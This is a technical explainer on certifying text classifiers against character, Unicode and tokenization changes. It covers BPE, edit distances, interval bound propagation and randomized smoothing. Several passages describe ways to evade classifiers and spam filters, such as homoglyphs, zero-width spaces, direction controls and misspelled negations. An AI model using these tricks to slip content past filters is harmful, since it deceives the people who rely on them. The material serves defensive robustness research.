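# Certified robustness of text classifiers when characters, Unicode encoding or tokenization change

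## From a raw string to a certified prediction

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate mail. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a small change to the text (a synonym, a misspelling, an extra word) can alter the label they give. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have tended to break them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues recount in *RS-Del* (2023) that new attacks broke six of the nine defences due to appear at a 2018 machine-learning conference, months before it took place.

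A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction is the same for every input in a stated set around a given input, so no attack within that set can change the prediction, even one that nobody has thought of yet. For text, the set usually consists of sequences of words or of tokens, the units that a model processes. But people type strings, which software converts into these sequences in several steps. Whether the proof applies to what someone typed depends on those steps.

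### From bytes to words

A classifier that labels opinions as positive or negative receives the sentence "the film was great" as bytes. These bytes encode characters, and the Unicode standard gives each character a number, called its code point. The Unicode Consortium allows for 1,114,112 code points and writes them in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+", so the Latin small letter a is U+0061. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for code points up to U+007F, which include the English alphabet, two bytes up to U+07FF, three up to U+FFFF and four above that (Yergeau, 2003, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*). The example sentence has 18 characters, including three spaces, and therefore takes 18 bytes. The word "great" is 67 72 65 61 74 in hexadecimal.

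The text then enters the tokenizer, which has four stages according to the *Tokenizer* documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used open-source library. A normalizer cleans the string, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into word-like pieces, a tokenization model cuts those pieces into subwords and looks up their ID numbers, and a post-processor adds any markers the network requires at the beginning and end.

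Normalization exists because one visible text can have several encodings. An é may be the single code point U+00E9 or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0065 U+0301, and Yergeau warned in 2003 that such pairs cause security problems wherever software compares strings. Some normalizers do much more than reconcile encodings. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, the tokenizer for one version of Google's language model BERT turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Other tokenizers skip this stage, which Hugging Face's *Components* describes as optional. The film sentence is lower-case and has no accents, so BERT's normalizer leaves it unchanged.

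The pre-tokenizer then splits it into "the", "film", "was" and "great". Different pre-tokenizers use different rules. Hugging Face compares three of them on "Hello, how are you?", typed with two spaces before "you". BERT's splits on spaces and punctuation, drops the doubled space and returns six pieces. The one for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps the spaces and returns seven pieces, one of them a bare space. The one for T5, another Google model, splits only on whitespace and returns four pieces, with the comma still attached to "Hello". A proof about "every text that differs in one word" therefore depends on which pre-tokenizer is used to count words.

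### Byte-pair encoding on a toy vocabulary

A classifier could use the four words directly as tokens, and many certified classifiers do, but some words will be missing from the vocabulary. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) compares ways to split a German corpus into tokens. Splitting it into whole words gave 100 million tokens of 1,750,000 types and left 1,079 unknown tokens in the test set. Splitting it into single characters left no unknown tokens but increased the corpus to 550 million tokens. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the paper's compromise, also left no unknown tokens and needed 112 million tokens of 63,000 types.

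BPE learns its vocabulary from a training corpus. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges that pair into a new symbol everywhere, and repeats this for a number of merges that the designer chooses. It ignores pairs that cross a word boundary. The result is a list of merge rules, ranked in the order BPE found them. From the words "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", it learns the pieces "low" and "est", among others, and can then split "lowest", which was not in the corpus, into those two pieces.

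Applying the list to new text is a separate procedure, which *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023) defines exactly. It starts with every symbol as its own token. At each step, it finds the highest-ranked rule that applies anywhere in the sequence and merges the leftmost pair that fits it. It stops when no rule applies.

A toy tokenizer illustrates this. Its starting symbols are all Unicode characters, its pre-tokenizer splits text at spaces and discards them, and it has four merge rules, in this order: (e,a), (g,r), (ea,t), (gr,eat). It tokenizes "great" as follows.

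| Rule applied | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | g, r, e, a, t |
| (e,a) | g, r, ea, t |
| (g,r) | gr, ea, t |
| (ea,t) | gr, eat |
| (gr,eat) | great |

After the first merge, the rule (ea,t) could already apply, but (g,r) goes first because it ranks higher. The order doesn't affect the result for this word, but it can make a large difference for other strings. With the rules (b,c), (a,b), (c,d) and (ab,cd), an example from Berglund and van der Merwe, the string "abcd" ends as a, bc, d, because the first rule merges the b and c that the other rules need. If (a,b) is at the top of the list instead, the same string becomes one token.

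Because the ranking is fixed, every string has exactly one outcome, its canonical tokenization. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) relies on this uniqueness and describes BPE as the most commonly used tokenization method. Some software libraries apply a rule everywhere in the string before they check the ranking again, while others check it after every merge. Berglund and van der Merwe prove that both methods give the same result if earlier rules build every multi-character piece that a later rule needs. The toy list meets this requirement because earlier rules build "ea", "gr" and "eat" before later rules need them.

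The toy tokenizer has no merges for the rest of the sentence, so "the", "film" and "was" stay split into single letters, and the whole sentence comes to eleven tokens. A real vocabulary, such as GPT-2's with 50,257 tokens, has single tokens for common English words.

The last two steps are numerical. The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token, its embedding, so a sequence of L tokens becomes an array of L rows. The simplest film-review classifier in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) treats words as tokens, averages their vectors, and passes the average through a small two-layer network to get a single number, which decides between positive and negative. Tokens with similar spellings need not have similar vectors. For example, the network receives one row for "great" but five different rows for "g,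 r, e, a, t", although a reader recognizes the same word in both.

### What a certificate promises

*RS-Del* (Huang et al.) defines a certificate for a classifier f at an input x as a guarantee that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a neighbourhood of x. If the neighbourhood contains every input within r edits of x, the certified radius is the largest r for which the guarantee holds.

The neighbourhood is too large to check one member at a time. When Jia and colleagues allowed each word of a film review to change into a few similar words, the median review had 10³¹ variants. Certification methods therefore cover the whole set at once. Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every activation in the network, while randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and certifies the majority vote. A method is sound if it never issues a false certificate,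 but a sound method may still fail to certify a robust prediction. Jia and colleagues bound a set of outcomes that contains all the real ones and possibly some that no permitted input produces, so a failed check does not prove that an attack exists. Smoothing estimates the vote from samples, so its certificates hold only with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

A classifier that answers "positive" to everything has an unlimited certified radius, so the usual measure of robustness also takes accuracy into account. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at r. If the certification method is sound, this figure is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within r edits. It can fall steeply as r grows. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and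 Cevher, 2025) reports 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2 on AG-News, a dataset for classifying news items by topic.

The distance in that title is one of two that recur in this field. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and it needs no equal lengths. Between "great" and "reats" the Hamming distance is 5, because every position differs, and the Levenshtein distance is 2: delete the g, add an s. To compute it, a program fills a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i symbols of one sequence and the first j of the other:

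D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two current symbols agree and 1 if they do not, and where D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j.

The same radius covers more strings under Levenshtein distance than under Hamming distance. Over the 26 lower-case letters, 126 strings lie within Hamming distance 1 of "great", including "great" itself, and 282 lie within Levenshtein distance 1. The additional strings all have four or six letters. Leaving them out matters in practice. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single inserted word voids any certificate that covers only substitutions.

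### Six edits, and the unit of a radius

A radius also needs a unit, and six changes to the film sentence make the reason visible. All of them concern the word "great".

The synonym edit changes "great" to "excellent". The typo changes "great" to "grwat", with w typed instead of the neighbouring e. The split inserts a space to give "gre at". The look-alike edit replaces the Latin a with the Cyrillic а, U+0430, which most fonts draw the same way. The Unicode Consortium allows such duplicates because the letters belong to different scripts; Latin, Cyrillic and Greek each have their own "o". The invisible edit inserts a zero-width space, U+200B, between the e and the a. The re-cut leaves the string unchanged but gives the model the tokens "gr" and "eat" instead of "great".

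| Edit | Words changed | Code points changed | Bytes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "excellent" | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Typo: "grwat" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split: "gre at" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Look-alike: Cyrillic а | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invisible: zero-width space | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Re-cut: "gr" and "eat" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are Levenshtein distances, with words separated at ordinary spaces and bytes counted in UTF-8. The split counts as two word edits, because "gre" replaces "great" and "at" is new. The zero-width space counts as one word edit only if the program that separates the words does not treat it as a space. Measured in the toy tokenizer's tokens, the synonym edit counts as nine edits, because nine single-letter tokens replace one token. The re-cut counts as two, although it is zero in every column of the table.

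A claim such as "robust to one edit" can be checked only if it states what counts as an edit. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues report 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes for a program that detects malware in executable files. *CERT-ED* reports a median certified radius of 2 on AG-News, counted in whole words separated by spaces, for texts that average about 38 words. These radii can't be compared directly, because one word edit can replace "great" with a string of any length that contains no spaces, and so doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bytes.

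The unit for counting edits is also an assumption about the attacker, and it need not match the model's input units. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues use an "adversary's tokenizer" to define one edit, while the classifier can use a different tokenizer. Similarly, *RS-Del* can count edits to machine instructions instead of single bytes by treating each instruction as one element of the sequence.

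### The coverage condition

A certificate about token sequences becomes a certificate about strings under one condition. Let R be the set of raw strings that a user or attacker may submit in place of the original, with the original among them. Let N be the normalizer and T the rest of the tokenizer, so that a string s reaches the classifier as T(N(s)). Let C be the certified set, the token sequences for which the proof shows that f gives one and the same label. The guarantee reaches R when

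T(N(R)) ⊆ C,

that is, when every permitted string, after normalization and tokenization, lands inside the certified set. The argument takes one line: if s is in R, then T(N(s)) is in C, and f gives it the label that it gives the original.

Whether a certificate covers changes of capitalization can depend on the normalizer. Suppose that R contains the film sentence in every mixture of upper and lower case. If the normalizer lower-cases everything, all those strings become the same token sequence, and the condition holds for any C that contains that sequence. If the normalizer preserves case instead, the network and the proof are unchanged, but a sentence containing "GREAT" may become a token sequence outside C. If the classifier mislabels that sequence, the claim "certified against changes of capitalization" is false for R, even though the proof about C is correct. The condition is sufficient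 but not necessary, because the classifier may also be right about sequences outside C that the proof does not cover.

The formula also assumes that every input passes through T, but the re-cut does not pass through it. A system that accepts token numbers directly, or segments text non-canonically, can give the model sequences that T never produces. The set to compare with C is then every sequence that can reach the model.

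A similar gap exists in the arithmetic at the other end of the pipeline. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, examined verifiers that correctly bound the output a network would have at full numerical precision. Real hardware rounds, so the result depends on the precision and the order of the operations. They built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested proved vulnerable. An ordinary developer will not produce such an adversarial network by accident, but a single typing error can be enough to take T(N(R)) outside C.

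## Interval bounds over word substitutions

The certified set C in the coverage condition is easiest to describe when an attacker may only replace words with listed alternatives. Jia and colleagues built such a set in 2019 and trained what they describe as the first models with a robustness proof covering the whole set. For an input x of L words, the list S(x,i) contains the original word at position i and its permitted substitutes. C contains every sequence that takes one word from each list, in order. For example, if a four-word input contains "film" with two substitutes, "great" with three, and two words with none, C contains 3 × 4 = 12 sentences, each four words long.

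The lists are adapted from an earlier attack that looks for synonyms to make a classifier err. A word's candidates are up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a maximum distance, in a space of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. At test time, a language model also removes any candidate that makes the surrounding text much less probable. The original attack recomputed the lists after every replacement, so a word could drift far from its original meaning over several steps. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the unaltered text, and allow one replacement per position. This fixes the set of allowed texts in advance, as a proof about all of them requires.

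### From a list to a box

The network receives vectors, so the list for a position becomes a handful of points. Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces these points with the smallest box that contains them. If φ(w) is the vector of word w and j numbers its coordinates, the sides of the box at position i are

ℓ_ij = min φ(w)_j and u_ij = max φ(w)_j, taken over all w in S(x,i).

In an invented example with two coordinates, a and b, "great" lies at (0.9, 0.2), and its two substitutes lie at (1.0, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3). The classifier uses only this word. It computes the score 2a − b − 0.5 and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. The box runs from 0.6 to 1.0 in a and from 0.1 to 0.3 in b. The score is lowest where a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4. Every point in the box scores at least 0.4, so the method certifies the prediction.

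Now suppose the classifier represents every unknown word by one vector at (0, 0), and the substitution list has to allow for such a word. The box then starts at 0 in both coordinates, and the lower bound drops to 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8. Certification fails, as it should, because the unknown word scores −0.5 and the classifier would label it "negative".

The bound is lower than −0.5 because the box has a corner at (0, 0.3), where there is no word. The method can therefore fail to certify a prediction that no allowed substitution changes. If the unknown-word vector were at (0.35, 0), for example, the lowest score among the four words would be 0.2, but the lower bound would be −0.1.

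### Carrying the box through the network

A real network has many layers, and IBP needs a rule for each operation in them. For a linear step with weights w and constant c, the output interval has centre μ and half-width r:

μ = w · (ℓ + u)/2 + c, r = |w| · (u − ℓ)/2.

In the example without the unknown word, the box has centre (0.8, 0.2) and half-widths 0.2 and 0.1. This gives μ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, so the score lies between 0.4 and 1.4. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval bounds its output. The interval [−0.8, 1.2] becomes [0, 1.2].

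These two rules already existed for image classifiers. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and for the softmax, which language models need. The product of two intervals has its extremes among the four products of their ends. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], those are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result is [−4, 8]. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a model with attention uses these weights to decide how much each word contributes. The weight of word c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

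u = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓ_j) ), with the sum over all j ≠ c.

Swapping the upper and lower ends gives the smallest weight. For two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. IBP passes these intervals on separately, so the next layer's bounds must cover the case where both weights are 0.73, although the weights always add up to 1. The bounds become loose mainly because IBP discards such relationships between values.

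The last step bounds the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. For a positive review with score s, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). This falls as s rises, so its maximum over the box occurs at the lowest score. In the example, the loss is 0.29 for "great", at most 0.51 over the three listed words, and at most 1.17 after adding the unknown word at (0, 0).

### Training on the bound

Applying these rules to an ordinary network achieves almost nothing. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the best certified accuracy of a normally trained model was 0.8%. Jia and colleagues therefore included the bound in the quantity that training minimizes:

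(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the loss).

For IMDB they set κ to 0.8, so the example above would contribute 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0.51 ≈ 0.47. They began training with boxes shrunk to a point and gradually enlarged them to full size. Without this warm-up, certified accuracy on the development set fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network (CNN), which reads short windows of neighbouring words, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for the model that averages word vectors. The network also learns to transform the word vectors before the method draws the boxes, so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. When they used the original vectors, or drew the boxes before the transformation, no CNN exceeded 52.2%.

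They measured each IMDB model's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews. The attack used a genetic algorithm to search for harmful combinations of substitutes. Since the search can miss some, accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit.

| Model and training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
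| CNN, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, with random substitutions added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, trained on the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Averaged word vectors, trained on the bound | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM, trained on the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy on these reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0% for the CNN trained on the bound. For the CNN trained on random substitutions, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%, so the bounds are informative mainly for networks trained to have tight ones. The LSTM, which reads the words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, does worst of the three. Jia and colleagues suspect that its bounds loosen over its long chain of computations.

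Training for the guarantee lowered the CNN's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. Training also took two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

### What the box holds fixed

The proof assumes that the number of words, the boundaries between them, and the list of allowed substitutes at each position are fixed in advance. Software that runs before the network can change all three.

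The IMDB models have a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and Jia and colleagues delete any word outside it before the text reaches the model. They do this because such words have no listed substitutes, so a model could otherwise achieve high certified accuracy by basing its predictions on words that the simulated attacker can't change. With raw strings, though, deletion can produce a sequence outside C. If "grwat" is not in the vocabulary, "the film was grwat" reaches the classifier as "the film was", which has three words, while every member of C has four.

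An attacker can use this to remove chosen words. Misspelling "not" as "nto" turns "The film was not great" into "the film was great" for the classifier, although any reader would still see the negation. A certificate for the original sentence does not cover this change, however large its synonym lists are.

The six example edits have the following results, assuming the misspelled forms are not in the vocabulary and no earlier step corrects them.

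| Edit | Words that reach the classifier | In the certified set? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | the, film, was, excellent | only if "excellent" is on the list for "great" |
| Typo | the, film, was | no |
| Split | the, film, was, at | no |
| Look-alike | the, film, was | no |
| Invisible | the, film, was | no |
| Re-cut | the, film, was, eat (if someone supplies the pieces directly) | no |

Splitting "great" into "gre at" turns the four-word sentence into five words. The deletion rule then removes "gre", which isn't in the vocabulary, so the sentence has four words again, but "at" isn't a substitute for "great". If "gre" were in the vocabulary, all five words would reach the classifier. The classifier may still label all these sentences correctly.

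Deletions would be harder to add for some networks than for others. One of the SNLI models adds up the word vectors of each sentence, so deleting a word has the same effect as replacing its vector with zeros. Stretching the box to include the zero vector would cover the deletion exactly. The simplest IMDB model averages the vectors, so a deletion also changes the number it divides by. In a CNN, a deletion makes previously separated words adjacent, and no box around a single position can describe that change.

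### Could the lists include typos?

Jia and colleagues write that IBP can handle typos "in principle", and that typos produce more variants per word than their lists of synonyms do. With 26 lower-case letters, a word of n letters has 25n distinct variants from substituting one letter, 25(n + 1) + 1 from inserting one, at most n from deleting one, and at most n − 1 from swapping two neighbouring letters.

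| One-step typos | Five letters ("great") | Eight letters |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 125 | 200 |
| Distinct insertions | 151 | 226 |
| Deletions | 5 | up to 8 |
| Swaps | 4 | up to 7 |
| Total | 285 | up to 441 |

The synonym lists have at most eight entries besides the original word. Larger sets are also practical, because a computer can quickly find the smallest and largest of 286 numbers for each coordinate. The difficulty is how wide the box becomes, which depends on how the model handles a misspelling.

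Suppose every misspelling had its own vector, unrelated to that of the correct word. As a rough estimate, if the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, 286 such vectors would span about 5.7 standard deviations in each coordinate, and a vocabulary of 50,000 would span about 8.4. The box for one word would then cover about two thirds of the vocabulary's range in every coordinate. Synonyms give much smaller boxes, because their vectors start out close together and training can move them closer. Training could in theory do the same for misspellings, and one family of defences goes as far as giving a word and its typos the same encoding.

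A classifier with a fixed vocabulary maps the 285 typos of "great" to only four or five vectors. Most of the typos are not words and can share the unknown-word vector, while a few, such as "treat", "greet" and "greats", have their own. But substitutions can occur at all positions at once, so the certified set would also contain the sequence in which every word is unknown, which is the same for all texts of a given length. The classifier gives this sequence one label, so it can't be certified on both positive and negative reviews of that length. If both labels are equally common at every length, certified accuracy cannot exceed 50%, however good the network is. The same argument applies to deletion, because every text can be reduced to the empty text.

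A usable certificate for typos therefore needs to limit how many words may contain a typo. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes how to build such a limit into IBP. For a limit of δ replacements, the method creates a point for every word and every substitute by taking the original text and moving that word's vector δ times as far as the substitute would move it. It then uses the convex hull of these points, which contains all their weighted averages. A text with δ replacements is the average of δ such points, so the hull contains it. The resulting bound is loose. For a linear score, it counts the single worst replacement δ times, even if the others are harmless.

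A review of 200 five-letter words has 200 × 285 = 57,000 variants with a single typo. A program can classify them all, however they are tokenized, so no bounds are necessary. With typos in two different words, there are about 1.6 billion variants. Interval bounds become worthwhile somewhere between these figures, provided that a misspelled word still occupies exactly one position. This condition can fail in a subword model, where "great" is one token and "grwat" may be several. Reading single characters instead would not solve this for every typo, because an extra letter shifts the position of everything after it.

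### Deeper networks

Interval bounds also loosen as a network gets deeper. A linear step multiplies the half-width of an interval by the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 2 in each layer, ten layers widen an interval by a factor of 1,024, even if positive and negative weights largely cancel in the real network. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes plain IBP poorly suited to transformers, deep attention-based networks such as BERT and GPT-2.

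Their solution limits IBP to a shallow encoder at the beginning. The encoder turns a text into a vector, and IBP bounds how far the listed substitutions can move that vector. Randomized smoothing, with Gaussian noise added to this vector, then lets the deep classifier on top tolerate any shift up to

(σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the average scores of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the tolerated shift is about 1.28. If the IBP bound is smaller, the prediction has a probabilistic certificate. Zhao and colleagues report 76.5% certified accuracy on IMDB, 7.2 percentage points more than the next best method. They also attacked the model with edits measured by Levenshtein distance, but that was only an experiment. Their theorem, as they apply it, covers word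 substitutions from a list. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, do without layer-by-layer bounds altogether and take a vote over random synonym replacements.

Other researchers have kept the layer-by-layer approach and replaced the intervals with something tighter. Attention is the hard part, because its scores are sums of products q·k in which both factors vary. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) cannot be negative, which rearranges to

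qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

The expression (q_U − q)(k − k_L) gives a second upper bound of the same kind. When both factors lie between 0 and 1, the two bounds are qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k, whereas interval arithmetic gives only qk ≤ 1. At q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the product qk is 0.18, and the three bounds are 0.2, 0.9 and 1, respectively.

An earlier verifier always used the first bound. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two in a proportion that an optimizer adjusts for each product. Any mixture is a valid bound. They tested ten sentiment analysis models with one to six layers, including two versions of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. In each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how far the vector of a single word can move before the proof fails. Distance is the sum of the changes in the vector's coordinates.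 For one-layer models, the new method did about as well as the earlier verifier. It certified distances up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT.

These distances are hard to translate into edits. A synonym, or a misspelling that remains one token, is covered if its vector lies within the certified distance of the original word's vector. Liu and colleagues list variations in tokenization among the threats that such a certificate can remove. Their property does not support this claim for most of those variations, because it assumes that the perturbed input has the same number of rows as the original, one per word. If the tokenizer splits "great" into "gr" and "eat", the input gains a row, and the distance between the two inputs is undefined.

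In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) asks how hard it would be to compute exact answers for a single attention head, the component that computes one set of attention weights. The head's output is a weighted average, Σ exp(s_j)·h_j / Σ exp(s_j), where s_j is the score of position j and h_j is the value the head reads there. This average exceeds a threshold λ exactly when the sum of exp(s_j)·(h_j − λ) is positive. If the word at the position whose output is being computed is fixed, each term depends on only one other word, so a program can pick the worst substitute for each position separately. It then repeats this for every candidate word at the fixed position. With eight candidates at each of 20 positions, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, but the program needs only about 1,200 scores.

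Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard with boxes instead of lists, even for two tokens. So for one head, replacing the points with a box, which makes IBP fast, turns an easy exact problem into one with no known efficient solution. The advantage of lists is hard to keep in a deep network, though, because after the first layer, the vector at each position depends on the words chosen at all the others. Separate lists then no longer describe the next layer's input.

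Ataei constructs an approximate bound for cases where boxes or similar regions are unavoidable, and tests it on all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. It was tighter than standard linear bounds on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The bound limits how much one head can contribute to the output for a fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't certify a label for a text.

### Growth bounds

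A different approach skips the box and bounds how steeply the network can react. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a number M_j for each input coordinate j that the slope of the output in that direction never exceeds. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add numbers B_jk that limit how fast the slopes themselves change. If a substitution moves coordinate j by δ_j, then according to their theorem the output changes by at most

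Σ M_j·|δ_j| + ½ Σ B_jk·|δ_j|·|δ_k|.

In the example with the score 2a − b − 0.5, the slopes are 2 and 1, and the second sum is zero. Replacing "great" at (0.9, 0.2) with the word at (0.6, 0.3) changes the score by at most 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The score starts at 1.1, so it stays at or above 0.4, the same bound as with IBP.

However, the second sum cannot improve the certificate. M_j limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so the first sum is already a valid bound as long as the straight path between the two inputs stays inside that region. Adding a positive quantity only loosens the bound. If limiting the curvature helps, it does so by making the trained network smoother.

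The published results don't show whether it does. Bouri and colleagues trained CNNs and LSTMs on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset for sorting questions into ten topics. They report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for the Yahoo CNN, 23.4 points more than the 2025 method. The paper defines this measure as accuracy under one search attack, and it was computed on 1,000 questions that the model had already classified correctly. The result is evidence that this attack usually fails, but another attack might succeed.

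The model classifies 63.3% of the unaltered Yahoo questions correctly, and 90.7% of those correctly classified questions is about 57% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 49% for the 2025 method, so the new method is still ahead. On IMDB, the 2025 method is ahead for the CNN under the same attack, with about 76% compared with 73% for the new method.

Even these comparisons depend on whether all the models were scored the same way. For a CNN trained with IBP, Bouri and colleagues list 81.7% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews and 76.0% under the genetic attack. Jia and colleagues measured nearly the same figures, 81% and 75.0%, over all reviews, including those the model misclassified before the attack. If the 76.0% also covers all reviews, the comparable figure for the new CNN is about 66%, which is ten points below the IBP model instead of seven points above it.

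The growth-bound certificate also compares two inputs coordinate by coordinate, so both must have the same length. In 2019, Jia and colleagues said they would like to handle word insertions and deletions next. In 2026, Bouri and colleagues describe their method as suited to fixed-length substitutions and leave word deletion to future work.

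## Look-alike letters, invisible characters and Unicode normalization

The look-alike and invisible edits do not change how "the film was great" appears on a screen, but they take the sentence outside the certified sets of the previous section. One remedy is to undo them in the normalizer, the step N in the coverage condition, much as lower-casing undoes changes of capitalization. The Unicode Consortium publishes several rules for this, but none undoes every change described below, and the more thorough ones also merge texts that mean different things.

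### Changes that a reader cannot see

Homoglyphs are different characters with the same shape, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а. Whole words can also look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists the English word "scope" beside "ѕсоре", spelled with five Cyrillic letters.

Invisible characters take up no width. Most have a legitimate use. The zero-width space marks where a line may break, and others control how neighbouring letters join. The Unicode Consortium recommends that programs that do not support such a character show nothing in its place, not even the box that stands for a missing symbol.

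Software stores text in reading order, and an algorithm displays Hebrew and Arabic from right to left. A direction control character can force Latin letters to display from right to left too, so that a word stored backwards appears forwards. Some programs also execute the backspace character, U+0008, when they display a stored string, which hides the letter before it from the reader.

Other changes use characters that can be encoded in more than one way, such as é. The first two letters of "film" can also be written as the single character ﬁ (U+FB01), a ligature.

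The costs in this table are Levenshtein distances from the ordinary spelling.

| Change | Code points | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а in "great" | 1 | 2 |
| Zero-width space in "great" | 1 | 3 |
| é as a plain e and a combining accent | 2 | 3 |
| "film" with the ligature ﬁ | 2 | 3 |
| An extra letter and a backspace after "great" | 2 | 2 |
| "great" stored backwards between two direction controls | 6 | 10 |

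The text in all six rows looks practically the same to a reader, but a certificate for one code-point edit covers at most two of the rows, and a certificate for one byte edit covers none.

### What each tokenizer makes of them

A classifier with a fixed list of words treats "great" spelled with a Cyrillic а like any other misspelling and either deletes it or replaces it with the unknown-word token.

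BERT uses a subword method called WordPiece, which works through each word from the left and always takes the longest matching piece in its vocabulary. If no piece fits at some point, the whole word becomes the unknown token. Suppose the vocabulary contains "great", "gre" and all single Latin letters, but nothing in Cyrillic. If the "a" in "great" is replaced with the Cyrillic "а", WordPiece takes "gre" but has no piece that begins with "а", so the whole word becomes the unknown token. If the vocabulary does include Cyrillic letters, the result is "gre", "а", "t", a combination that hardly ever occurs in the network's English training text.

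Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 uses, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of from characters, so it never needs an unknown token. With the toy tokenizer's four merge rules, the look-alike edit gives the network five tokens instead of one (gr, e, D0, B0, t), where D0 and B0 are the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter. The invisible edit gives it seven (gr, e, E2, 80, 8B, a, t). A real vocabulary may have single tokens for common byte sequences, including some foreign letters, which would lower these counts.

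### Do such characters reach a classifier?

*Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to these changes as a way to attack language software without a visible trace. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) recount in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* that the attack worked against systems from Microsoft and Google and against open-source models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. The attacker needed access only to a model's outputs.

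Such an attack matters in practice only if the altered characters reach the classifier intact. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending text messages from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone, with ten messages of each type to each phone over SMS and ten over RCS, its internet-based successor. All the messages with look-alike letters or invisible characters arrived intact and displayed correctly. Messages with a reversed display order failed because the sending app corrupted the direction control before transmission. Forty successes in forty attempts are still consistent with a loss rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence, and a different app might preserve the direction control.

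The same study tested the spam filters that recipients rely on in three messaging apps, three online services and 11 published models from Hugging Face (another 22 were downloaded but would not run). Salman and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection of 67,010 dating from 2012 to 2024, and created altered versions of 300 of the spam messages. They report that every system was vulnerable to the altered messages.

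Many of the filters were already weak on unaltered spam. The best app missed 8.0% of it, the most accurate published model missed 9.4%, and one online service missed 85.4%. A certificate cannot fix this, because certified accuracy never exceeds accuracy on unaltered text.

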